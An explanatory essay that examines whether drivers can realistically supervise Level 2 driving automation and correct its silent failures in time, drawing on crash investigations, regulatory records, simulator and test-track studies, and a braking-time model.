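# Can a driver supervise an autopilot and correct it in time?

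## What the driver is asked to do, and the argument that it cannot be done

Supervised automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road throughout and corrects its mistakes. Engineers call it Level 2, after the scale in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, which sets technical standards for vehicles. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that needs no human driver on any road). A basic Level 2 system combines two older devices: adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, and lane centring, which follows the painted lines. More ambitious versions stop at red lights, make turns, or work with the driver's hands off the wheel.

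Manufacturers sell these systems on the condition that the driver keeps watch. Critics reply that no human can meet that condition, and that it is therefore unfair to blame drivers who don't.

### What the system does and what it leaves over

In a chart for the general public, SAE International (2021) states that a driver using a Level 2 system must "constantly supervise" it and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Someone using such a system is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor" in *Levels of Automation*.

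SAE International assigns roles according to how engineers designed the system, regardless of what the people in the car do, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver and still has a duty to supervise. Assigning this duty to the driver is not evidence that anyone can perform it.

In conditional automation, or Level 3, the system drives by itself within its operating limits, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the manufacturer designed it. The driver may look away but must resume driving after a takeover request, a signal from the car that allows a stated time to respond. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, says in *Level 3 Automated Driving* that a mechanical breakdown may in rare cases require the driver to take over even without a request.

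The safety engineer Koopman stresses in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 automation need not warn of a problem, and that the driver is supposed to notice it and step in unprompted. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs the approval of Level 2 systems in the European Union and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, does require a system to notify the driver when it detects that it has left its operating limits or detects a failure such as a blocked sensor. But the same rules allow for limits that the system cannot detect, provided the manufacturer documents them and satisfies the approval authority that safety is not reduced. A system that classifies a stationary lorry as empty road has also detected no failure, so it gives no warning.

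Researchers call this a silent failure. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built one into a driving simulator at Delft. Their 24 participants travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic, and in every automated trial the system steered towards a collision with a motorcyclist. No alarm sounded, and participants could prevent the collision only by steering themselves. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the system might cause collisions, and each trial lasted under two minutes, whereas an owner on a motorway has to stay just as ready for a failure that may not happen this year.

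The levels are clearly defined, but drivers have trouble telling them apart. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite an earlier finding that 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car had reached the European market. They expect hands-off Level 2 systems to make the confusion worse. Some regulators share the worry. In 2026 Norway's representative told a UN working party that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle rules. That June the UN forum adopted a further series of amendments to Regulation 171 and a separate new regulation for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

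### A stationary vehicle at 108 km/h

A car with a Level 2 system might be travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, one evening when the system fails to recognise a stationary vehicle in the lane ahead. The system has been faultless for months, but this time the car doesn't slow or sound a warning.

A deliberate design choice can have a very similar result. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E. Ford designed that car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (about 105 km/h). "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. Ford did this to avoid false alarms, because at long range the system can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking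 suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The investigators found general warnings about cruise control in the owner's manual, but no mention of this limit.

A driver could go a long time without noticing such a limit. The restriction does not cover a car that brakes to a halt ahead, because that car has been moving. An owner might therefore watch the Ford slow smoothly behind traffic for weeks without learning that the restriction does apply to a vehicle that is already stopped.

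In February 2024 a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at 74.7 mph, struck a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its systems had braked or steered to avoid it. The crash is weak evidence that drivers cannot supervise an autopilot, because the NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead had also seen the Honda and swerved around it.

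### Three people in the driver's seat

Discussions of inattentive drivers tend to merge three people who differ in ways that matter: a sleeper, a daydreamer and a checker.

The sleeper is a driver who has dozed off, or who has leaned back to rest and stopped looking. At Level 2, both break the monitoring duty, which is to watch the road and the system continuously and correct errors unprompted. At Level 3, a driver who rests with open eyes while a film plays breaks no duty, so long as a takeover request will reach them, but one who is fast asleep is hardly "available to take over", as NHTSA asks at that level.

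The daydreamer looks at the road but thinks about work. Merat (2019) describes a driver who is not physically controlling the car but is monitoring the situation as "on the loop", and a driver who is doing neither as "out of the loop". On this account, monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop as well as attending to the road. By that standard the daydreamer breaks the Level 2 duty, though less plainly than the sleeper does. Merat treats these states as a continuum and adds that drivers in familiar surroundings can keep track of a situation without conscious effort, so a driver whose mind wanders may still be monitoring. At Level 3 the daydreamer does nothing wrong. At Level 2 the lapse is also hard to detect. Carmakers fit driver monitoring systems, usually a camera or a steering-wheel sensor, to judge whether the driver is attending, but UNECE concedes that these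 cannot yet directly assess cognitive disengagement.

The checker watches both the road and the car, checking whether the car has detected the brake lights ahead or is drifting towards the exit lane. This driver fulfils the duty to watch. If the checker still hits the stationary vehicle, they have failed only in the other half of the monitoring duty, which is to correct the car. Whether that failure counts as a breach depends on whether anyone could have made the correction.

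Evidence about one of these people applies poorly to the others. We cannot use a crash with a sleeper at the wheel to judge how fast a checker can react, or a reaction-time experiment on fresh volunteers to judge how drivers react in the third hour of a motorway journey. The San Antonio driver, who was looking at a screen, is in the same category as the sleeper.

### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument against the monitoring duty runs as follows.

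1. A driver cannot know in advance which obstacle, sign or road marking the system will misread (the knowledge premise).
2. Once the error shows, too little time remains to correct it (the time premise).
3. Nobody can watch constantly for hours while doing nothing (the attention premise).
4. Nobody may be blamed for failing to do the impossible (the fairness premise).

Conclusion: drivers cannot meet the monitoring duty, and it is wrong to blame them when they fail at it.

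The time premise compares the correction window with the driver's perception-response time. The correction window runs from the first sign that the system is failing to the last moment at which a driver can begin to react and still avoid the crash. The perception-response time runs from when a hazard becomes visible to when the driver begins to brake or steer. If the driver needs longer than the window allows, the crash happens even if the driver is willing to intervene.

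The knowledge premise proves little by itself, because a driver who does not know which error is coming can still brake when it comes. It matters to the argument because a driver who did know could act early. Someone who knew that the car would fail to detect a stationary vehicle beyond the next bend could take over before the bend, without quick reactions or months of vigilance. A driver without this knowledge has to catch errors as they happen, and too little time or too little attention is then enough to cause failure.

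A shortage of time and a shortage of attention can each occur without the other. If a van ahead changes lanes and uncovers the stationary vehicle 45 metres away, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second has a second and a half before impact. Even full braking from the first instant would barely stop the car, so perfect concentration does not help much. If the same vehicle is in plain view from 600 metres on a straight, empty road, the driver has 20 seconds. That is ample time for someone watching the road, but a driver who is daydreaming may not brake at all. A monitoring camera that kept every driver alert would therefore remove the attention problem without solving the van case. A lower speed limit would give drivers more time to correct the autopilot but might leave them just as bored.

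In practice the two problems make each other worse. Koopman imagines a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then runs the thousandth. A driver who has learned to trust the car at stop signs will take longer to react when it fails at one, so perception-response time grows as attention fades. Measurements on alert drivers will therefore tend to make the time premise look weaker than it is for people who have used a good system for months.

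The argument is far more plausible as a claim that no human can reliably correct such errors in time than as a claim that no human ever can. The straight road example shows that drivers sometimes can, but over enough hours and enough errors, anyone will fail to correct some of them. This is a problem for the duty as the authorities have worded it, because "constantly" and, in the UN rules, "permanently" leave no allowance for lapses.

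The weak reading gives less reason to excuse the driver from blame. A driver who catches nine errors out of ten presumably had some chance of catching the tenth. People who drive by hand also have lapses, yet hardly anyone concludes that they have no duty to look where they are going. A defender of the weak conclusion therefore has to show that supervising a car is much harder than driving one. One reason to expect this is that automation separates monitoring from control. In manual driving, as Merat describes it, the two go together because the driver has to keep looking at the road in order to steer. Only experiments can show how much harder supervising is.

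### An early version, and how far it reaches

Among philosophers, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) gave the fullest early statement of the argument, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They ask who should be held responsible for the crashes of cars that drive at least as safely as the average human. One candidate is the user, who would have a duty to pay attention and intervene.

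They are more favorable to this duty than the four premises might suggest. They write that if autonomous cars reduced accidents by fifteen percent, and a duty to intervene lowered the death rate by another fifteen, drivers would seem to have a moral obligation to look out for failures. They limit the obligation to cases in which a driver could reasonably anticipate the danger and react in time, and they consider it legitimate as long as the data show that it reduces accidents.

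They doubt that the data will show this. Accidents are hard to foresee, especially without a visibly tired or angry driver to hint at trouble, and intervening in time is even harder. A timely warning from the car would solve this, but they think it unrealistic to expect accidents to be that predictable in a car that already drives as well as a person. Drivers might also cause crashes by overriding the system when nothing was wrong. Attention is a separate problem, because even if a fully focused person could intervene, an idle one waiting for a very rare accident would probably not stay focused. They offer much of this as an educated guess. If it proves right, blaming the driver becomes a kind of defamation, since the driver never had a real chance to intervene. They conclude that a duty to intervene may serve as an interim solution while the technology develops, but becomes indefensible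 once people can no longer intervene effectively. From then on, they would have users share the costs of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, without being personally blamed.

Their point about blame also applies to today's Level 2 cars, since it does not depend on how well the car drives. Their test for the duty is harder to apply, because they have in mind cars that could manage alone, with the watching human as an extra layer of safety. A Level 2 system can't manage alone. By SAE's definition, which the NTSB quotes, there are events it "is not capable of recognizing or responding to", so comparing the car with and without a supervisor is far too easy a test of the duty. The supervised car should instead be compared with the same car driven by hand, with automatic emergency braking switched on. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research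 body, which found no lower crash rates in vehicles with Level 2 systems than in similar vehicles with crash-avoidance features alone. The study covered only two manufacturers and no model later than 2019, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

The knowledge and attention premises are weaker for a crude Level 2 system than for the cars that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin describe. In another of Koopman's examples, a car misses half the stop signs, so its driver stays ready at every one. The premises become stronger as the system improves. UNECE acknowledges in its own rules that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. Improvement alone does not move a car out of Level 2. Koopman points out that an advanced system may be practically indistinguishable from a robotaxi and remain Level 2 because the manufacturer says that a human is responsible for safety.

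The car at 108 km/h falls between the two cases. A system that made one potentially fatal error a year would be far more dangerous than an average driver if left unsupervised, yet it would seem faultless for months. To the driver, those months would feel much like being in the very safe car of the philosophers' discussion. Supervision would be just as tedious, even though the car would not be safe without it.

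## Whether the driver can know in advance that the system will make a mistake

Anyone who buys a car with a Level 2 system can know in general that it will sometimes misread a road sign. The knowledge premise is that drivers lack particular knowledge, such as that the system will misread the sign at the end of this street. That is surely right for most drivers, most of the time.

A driver doesn't need to predict a particular error to correct it. Driving instructors can't predict which junction a pupil will get wrong, but they correct pupils every day. They know that pupils make mistakes and what should happen at a junction, and they brake when it doesn't happen. In roughly the same way, a driver supervising an autopilot needs to know that the system makes mistakes and be able to see when the car isn't doing what a competent driver would do.

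A driver may also know that a system fails at a certain type of thing, such as stopped vehicles at motorway speed. This is almost as useful as knowing about a particular mistake in advance, because the driver can see a stopped vehicle coming and take over. Ford Mach-E owners lacked this knowledge only because the manual left it out. Ford's engineers had chosen the limit and could have described it in two sentences. The premise that a driver can't know about a mistake in advance is much stronger for errors that even the engineers couldn't have listed.

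Driverless Future's *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot*, a 2013 essay against requiring drivers to monitor the system, predicted that manufacturers would struggle to list what the car can and cannot handle once systems could drive in rain and in cities. The average driver would not be able to memorize such a list or apply it on the road.

### Why the errors are hard to predict

To make software recognise stop signs, engineers collect a great many images, label the ones that contain stop signs, and adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The finished network turns an image into scores by a rule that nobody wrote down. It works best on scenes that resemble its training images, but that resemblance depends on patterns of pixels that a driver has no reason to notice.

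How easy a task is for a person is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is for the car. Koopman gives the example of a system that can read traffic lights stacked vertically but not lights mounted side by side, though a driver would hardly think of these as different objects. *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things* (2024), a chapter on automated driving and criminal law, describes a Dutch crash from 2018 that killed the driver of a Volvo truck. The Volvo's camera failed to recognise a stationary truck in its lane, which a human would easily recognise from behind.

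The same chapter describes a 2017 case in which a Tesla built in 2014 hit a vehicle that had changed lanes. The manufacturer admitted that this model detected vehicles directly ahead well, but not vehicles that moved suddenly. Ford's restriction was nearly the reverse, applying to vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving, so experience with one car can mislead a driver in another.

Software also has to turn scores into decisions, usually with a cut-off. A low cut-off makes the car brake for shadows and bridge supports, while a high one makes it miss real obstacles. The driver knows neither the cut-off nor the score of the object ahead. Even a regulator has to request such details from the manufacturer. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the cut-off used by its software meant to detect poor visibility, the size of the training data, the number of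 examples showing fog, glare or dust, and the counts of false alarms and misses.

A driver can check what the car has recognised if the car displays it, somewhat as an instructor can watch a pupil's eyes. These displays are improving. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its most advanced Level 2 system. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) describes a new display in this version called Reality View, an overhead picture of the surroundings with the car's intended path drawn in. The model that steers the car also generates this picture. If the path ran through a stopped vehicle, an observant driver would have a warning before the car did anything wrong. But a driver checking the display is not looking at the road, and Teslarati cautions that the picture does not perfectly match what the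 sensors detect.

### Three errors from the driver's seat

Without such a display, the driver learns of an error only from the car's movements, and how soon depends on the error.

Suppose the car reads a 50 km/h sign as 80. The driver can notice the mistake when the wrong number appears on the dashboard or when the car speeds up, and can cancel the acceleration with a touch of the brake. If the car instead misses a sign that lowers the limit from 80 to 50, it continues at 80 with no change for the driver to feel, so only a driver who has read the sign can tell that anything is wrong. Tests in Belgium and Denmark showed that Teslas can have trouble reading and obeying speed limits and road signs, according to the Swedish news report *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* (Dagens PS), which also mentions a car driving onto a cycle path in Copenhagen.

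A driver may be looking at a stop sign and still have no evidence that the system has missed it until the car should start braking. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 50 km/h, with gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is about 48 metres. Until the car is 48 metres from the line, it behaves the same whether or not the system has detected the sign.

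The closest official parallel is an NHTSA investigation into traffic violations, including running red lights, by cars using FSD. The agency opened it in October 2025 with 58 incidents, and by December the count had reached 80, of which 62 came from drivers' complaints, according to Electrek (2026). According to regulators cited by Newsday, many of the Tesla drivers in accidents said they had no warning before the car behaved erratically.

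When the car approaches the stationary vehicle at 108 km/h, the time between seeing the hazard and seeing the error is even longer. On a straight road, the driver may see the vehicle from 600 metres away. If the car normally brakes for obstacles at 3 metres per second squared, it would start braking 150 metres away. For the first 450 metres, or 15 seconds, the driver cannot tell whether the car will brake. After that, the only sign of the error is that the car has not slowed down. The time left for a correction depends partly on how hard the car normally brakes. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared would start 225 metres away, so the driver could notice its failure to brake 75 metres sooner.

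A cautious driver could brake at 300 metres every time instead of waiting to see whether the car does. This is safe, but the driver is then doing the braking rather than supervising it, and never finds out whether the car would have stopped. Supervising the car, as opposed to driving it, means letting it continue for a while in situations where it might be about to fail.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctioning driver assistance, concludes that drivers are generally unsuited to detecting a dangerous situation by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. It recommends that the car warn drivers before entering a bend where the system may malfunction.

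### Limitations, misbehaviours and the thousandth stop sign

Some failures are easier to foresee. Koopman separates limitations from misbehaviours. Limitations are "predictable, evident boundaries of system operation" that the driver understands and can comfortably handle. For example, a system that makes no attempt to detect traffic lights has a limitation. Its driver knows at every red light that the car will not stop, so the knowledge premise is false for this system. Misbehaviours, such as a sudden swerve, violent acceleration or unexpected hard braking, are actions that an ordinary driver cannot be expected to counter. Koopman regards these as design defects, as well as limitations that an ordinary driver cannot manage.

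The missed stop sign falls between the two. The car does nothing violent, and a driver who knew what was coming could easily stop it. But there is no clear difference between this sign and the ones before it. In Koopman's view, a warning that the system "might not detect all traffic lights" has the same problem, because it doesn't tell the driver what to look for.

He concludes that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. But the better car leaves far fewer errors to catch, so whether he is right depends on how often the car and the driver each fail. Suppose the car fails at one red light in 1,000 and its trusting driver misses half of those failures. It then runs one red light in 2,000. If the same person would run one in 10,000 without the system, the system makes running a red light five times more likely. If the person would run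 one in 500, the system makes it four times less likely. These figures are invented, but they show that his claim holds only if a careful driver becomes much less ready to act when using the system.

Koopman describes a hypothetical car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and runs the thousandth. If a car fails at random at one stop sign in a thousand, about 37 percent of owners will see 999 correct stops in a row, compared with about 90 percent if it fails at one in ten thousand. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence of which of these two failure rates a car has, and at ten stop signs a day it takes more than three months to collect.

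Knowing the system's exact error rate would not help the driver much. A driver who knew that the car missed one sign in a thousand would still not know which sign it would miss. The only way to use the knowledge would be to be ready to intervene at every sign, and 999 times in a thousand the effort would turn out to be unnecessary. Unlike reacting in a tenth of a second, this is possible at any given sign, but few people would keep it up.

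### Fog and worn markings

Many operating limits refer to conditions, and it can be hard for a driver to tell when such a limit has been reached, even though conditions seem easier to foresee than individual mistakes. If a system does not work in fog, the driver can switch it off when fog appears, but drivers have no instrument for measuring how dense a cloud is or how worn a lane line is. Koopman asks how dense a wisp of cloud in a mountain pass has to be before it counts as fog, and how scuffed a line can be before it is no longer "visible".

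The system depends on what its camera can see, but drivers can only judge what they can see themselves. Low sun may dazzle the camera while a driver with the visor down can see quite well. A driver who has gone through light haze several times without trouble may also conclude that the stated limit is too cautious. Koopman lists this among the reasons people leave these systems on where they shouldn't.

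Even limits described in vague words have clear cases. A driver can recognise fog that hides the next car without an instrument, and can switch the system off when in doubt, so "I couldn't tell" is sometimes a poor excuse. Relying on the driver's judgement works less well on a road where the haze thickens and thins every few hundred metres. Koopman would have the car enforce limits that are a matter of degree, by alerting the driver and beginning an orderly handover when it detects fog.

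The reply also holds only if drivers have been given a reason to doubt the system. NHTSA's letter to Tesla quotes a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who answered a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked Tesla whether these statements were accurate. A customer who believed them would have had no reason to switch FSD off. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said that FSD failed to slow in fog for a railway crossing while a train was moving through it, and who swerved at the last moment. That is one driver's account, but a clear warning about fog might have mattered in such a case.

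### Eyes on the object

The best evidence on how much it helps drivers to know in general that the system can make mistakes comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). It describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, which tested how people respond when automation that has worked almost perfectly suddenly requires them to intervene. Most of the researchers worked at the carmaker Volvo.

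*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up of two of the experiments, which involved 76 of the drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. Then, as the car came over a crest, an object appeared in the lane 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. The object was an inflatable car for some drivers and a garbage bag for others. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

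The researchers prepared these drivers far better than a dealer prepares a customer. They gave 16 of them written instructions and the other 60 classroom training. They told everyone to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary, and gave examples of what the car might not handle, including objects in the lane. Reminders appeared on the dashboard when drivers looked away for too long or too often, and 30 of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

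The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no differently from the rest, and that some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. Afterwards, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

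These drivers knew about this type of failure, and they had the object in plain view for a few seconds, well ahead of time. Together, that is close to particular knowledge. But when they needed to act, the 21 did not believe that this was one of the cases they had heard about in the classroom. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, and conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need to act as well as on looking. Even if Ford had explained its restriction in the manual, some owners would presumably still have waited for the car to brake.

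The other 55 drivers, 72 percent of the total, avoided the object without knowing in advance when or where it would appear. This is direct evidence that drivers can fulfil the duty to correct the system without such knowledge, even in a difficult case, though a 28 percent crash rate would be far too high on a public road.

The 28 percent may be too high for ordinary driving, because volunteers on a test track may assume that nobody will let them come to harm, especially with a safety driver sitting behind them. The drivers also rated their trust in the car only after the event, so Pipkorn and colleagues' finding that only high-trust drivers crashed may partly reflect people explaining a crash to themselves. Expectation was not the only factor either. In an earlier analysis that they cite, 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding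 half hour. But the 28 percent may also be too low for owners, who have months to learn to trust a car rather than half an hour.

### Drivers who learn where the car fails

Owners also have months to learn the system's faults. Someone who drives the same route to work every day may discover that the car always misses the stop sign behind the hedge, and take over before reaching it. The premise that a driver can't know in advance that the system will make a mistake is wrong for that sign. Koopman accepts that people learn in this way. If a system gets confused at stop signs or motorway exits, its drivers will learn to be ready there.

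The same experience that makes a driver alert at the exit also makes the driver less attentive where the car has performed well. After watching it handle 50 or 100 red lights correctly, a driver learns that red lights need no attention. People can also learn only from failures that are frequent enough to form a pattern and mild enough to survive, so an error that happens once a year gives the owner nothing to learn from before it happens. Software updates make errors even harder to anticipate, since a new version may fix the known fault and introduce another somewhere else.

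Drivers can catch some errors without anticipating them. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study of Tesla users, one driver said an early version of FSD was easy to take over because, with hands on the wheel, a sudden jerk of the steering switches the system off automatically. This helps when the car swerves, which the driver can feel, but not when the car's mistake is to carry on as before.

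### Cars that report their own uncertainty

Driverless Future argued that a car full of sensors must be able to detect the situations it cannot handle, and should then alert the driver to take over. On this view, it makes no sense to require a casual driver to know more about the system's abilities than the system can detect.

How well software can warn the driver of a mistake depends on the kind of error. A dazzled or dirty camera produces an image with measurable faults that software can look for. Software can also report when an object has received a middling score and its classification is uncertain. But if the network scores a stationary lorry as empty road with high confidence, its output is the same as for a road that really is empty, so it contains no sign of uncertainty to report. A separate program could look for such mistakes, but it would be another recognition system with its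 own cut-off, and it would also miss some objects.

In *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025) propose using windscreen lights and sounds to guide a driver's gaze to a hazard that the car cannot identify. Their design assumes that an algorithm has already flagged the hazard as unidentified, which is the hardest step. They had not yet built a prototype.

Mistakes ought to be easiest to predict in poor visibility. Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In March 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its inquiry into that software to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did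 not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further similar crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA has concerns about the updated version as well. In April 2025, Tesla also announced a new way of processing camera signals that, according to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's claim, eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

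In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their cars had entered conditions in which FSD could not properly detect hazards. The agency asked Tesla to name any conditions that the system cannot recognise, and to say how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Drivers who are watching the road, as they are supposed to, can easily miss a silent yellow message. But drivers also learn to ignore frequent loud alarms, so NHTSA asked what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms.

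We cannot calculate how often the detector fails from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, because nobody has published how many times it worked. There may also have been more crashes, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying them all consistently. NHTSA has not reported how well the drivers could see, and some may have been as blinded as the cameras.

The investigation was still unresolved in the autumn of 2026. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the list of driver alerts and the question about false alarms. In an article about a crash that October, Digital Trends described the analysis as under way and listed no resulting recall.

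Even a flawless visibility detector would not help the driver at 108 km/h on a clear evening, because the cameras have an excellent view of the stationary vehicle but the software fails to recognise it. The driver has to notice, without a warning from the detector, that the car isn't slowing down.

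## How much time a watching driver has

A driver needs time as well as attention to correct a car that isn't slowing down. If the time premise is right, even the checker, who watches both the road and the car, has too little time. The checker's chance of correcting the car in time depends on how fast it is going, how early it normally brakes, how quickly the checker reacts and how hard they can brake.

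### The window for a stationary obstacle

The following calculation is an illustrative model with round numbers, not a measurement of any particular car.

A car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed *v*. When the system works, it brakes at a steady rate *a*, so it starts braking at a distance of *v*²/2*a*. If the car passes this point without slowing, that is the first sign of failure. The driver can brake harder than the system usually does, at an emergency rate *b*, and can therefore still stop from a distance of *v*²/2*b*. The car covers the ground between these two points at its full speed, which takes *v*/2*a* − *v*/2*b* seconds. The driver's perception-response time, *t*, has to fit into the same interval. Subtracting it gives the correction window:

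correction window = *v*/(2*a*) − *v*/(2*b*) − *t*

This is how long the driver can wait before starting to react. If the result is negative, even a driver who reacts at the first sign of failure will hit the obstacle.

For the car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), let *a* be 3 metres per second squared and *b* be 8, which is hard braking on a dry road. The system normally starts to brake 150 metres away, and the last chance to stop comes at 56 metres. The car covers the 94 metres between those points in 3.1 seconds, so the window is 3.1 seconds minus *t*. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the window is 1.6 seconds minus *t*.

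The window is shorter in town, even though a slower car needs less room to stop, because the system also starts braking much later, when the obstacle is 37.5 metres away instead of 150. Halving the speed cuts the distances to a quarter and the window to half.

The system's braking style and the road surface matter as much as the speed. The table gives the time available before subtracting *t*.

| Braking rates (m/s²) | At 54 km/h | At 108 km/h |
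|---|---|---|
| Gentle system (*a* = 2), dry road (*b* = 8) | 2.8 s | 5.6 s |
| Medium system (*a* = 3), dry road (*b* = 8) | 1.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Late-braking system (*a* = 4), dry road (*b* = 8) | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Medium system (*a* = 3), wet road (*b* = 5) | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |

Most published values of *t* come from people driving by hand. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, which collects such values for use in court cases, gives about 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake and 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for one surprised by an urgent hazard. If *t* is 1.3 seconds, the driver has 1.8 seconds to spare on the motorway and 0.3 seconds in town.

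Automation may make drivers slower to brake. The same study cites an experiment in which the system failed to respond to a braking car ahead. People using adaptive cruise control and lane centring took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than people driving by hand. Adding one second brings *t* to 2.3 seconds, which leaves the motorway driver 0.8 seconds to spare. The driver in town is 0.7 seconds too late and hits the obstacle at almost 50 km/h. But the study also cites evidence that drivers who know the system's limits and have experience with it can brake about as quickly as when driving by hand. The time premise therefore depends heavily on how well the driver knows the system.

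The model assumes that the driver knows where the car normally starts braking and notices at once that it hasn't, which makes the driver's chances look better than they are. After half a second of braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car has lost only about 5 km/h, so a car that is starting to slow and one that has missed the obstacle feel much alike at first. The model also leaves out some factors in the driver's favour. The driver may be able to steer around the obstacle, automatic emergency braking may help, and late braking still makes the impact less severe.

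If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, *v* is the difference between the two speeds. The driver of a car gaining on a lorry at 10 metres per second has only 1.0 second minus *t*, although a crash at that difference in speed is milder than hitting a stationary lorry at 108 km/h.

### When the car swerves

A driver can feel a swerve at once and doesn't have to wonder whether the car is about to act, but there is little room to correct it. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on either side. If a steering error accelerates the car sideways at a rate *e*, it reaches the edge of the lane, a distance *d* away, in √(2*d*/*e*) seconds. For this car, that is 1.3 seconds if *e* is 1 metre per second squared, and 0.7 seconds if *e* is 3. The driver has to act sooner than this, because the car needs some room to stop moving sideways.

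Drivers steering by hand react to an urgent surprise in 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, according to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. In the paper's own experiment, the system steered while 32 people with an average age of 29 rode in a simulator along a country road. After almost nine kilometres without a fault, the car entered a bend too tight for the system to follow within the sideways acceleration that UN rules allow. It drifted towards an oncoming car and crossed the centre line about a third of a second before a warning appeared.

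One participant, who had little confidence in such systems, steered through the bend by hand. None of the other 31 kept the car in its lane. They weren't distracted, and all reported noticing the problem as the car neared or began to cross the line. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because some had to put their hands back on the wheel first. The simulated system let them take their hands off for up to 15 seconds at a time, as real ones did under the same rules.

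This is good evidence for the time premise, since these were young, fresh drivers. It is weaker evidence that they would have crashed, because the oncoming vehicle was still 2.75 seconds away when the car crossed the line, which is longer than the slowest of those reactions. On a narrow road with a ditch or a cyclist beside the lane, they might not have had that extra time.

The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) mentions a similar result from another experiment, in which 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning.

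Drivers who expect a steering failure do far better. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had people supervise a simulated car on a sharp bend in trials lasting 15 seconds. In every trial the steering developed an error, which ranged from negligible to needing rapid action. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. They left the road only nine times in the whole experiment, even though in some trials they also had to count certain letters they heard. But an error always came within 15 seconds, and the researchers had told them that their task as supervisors was to keep the car within the road edges. To match their performance, a driver on a long journey would have to expect a failure at every bend.

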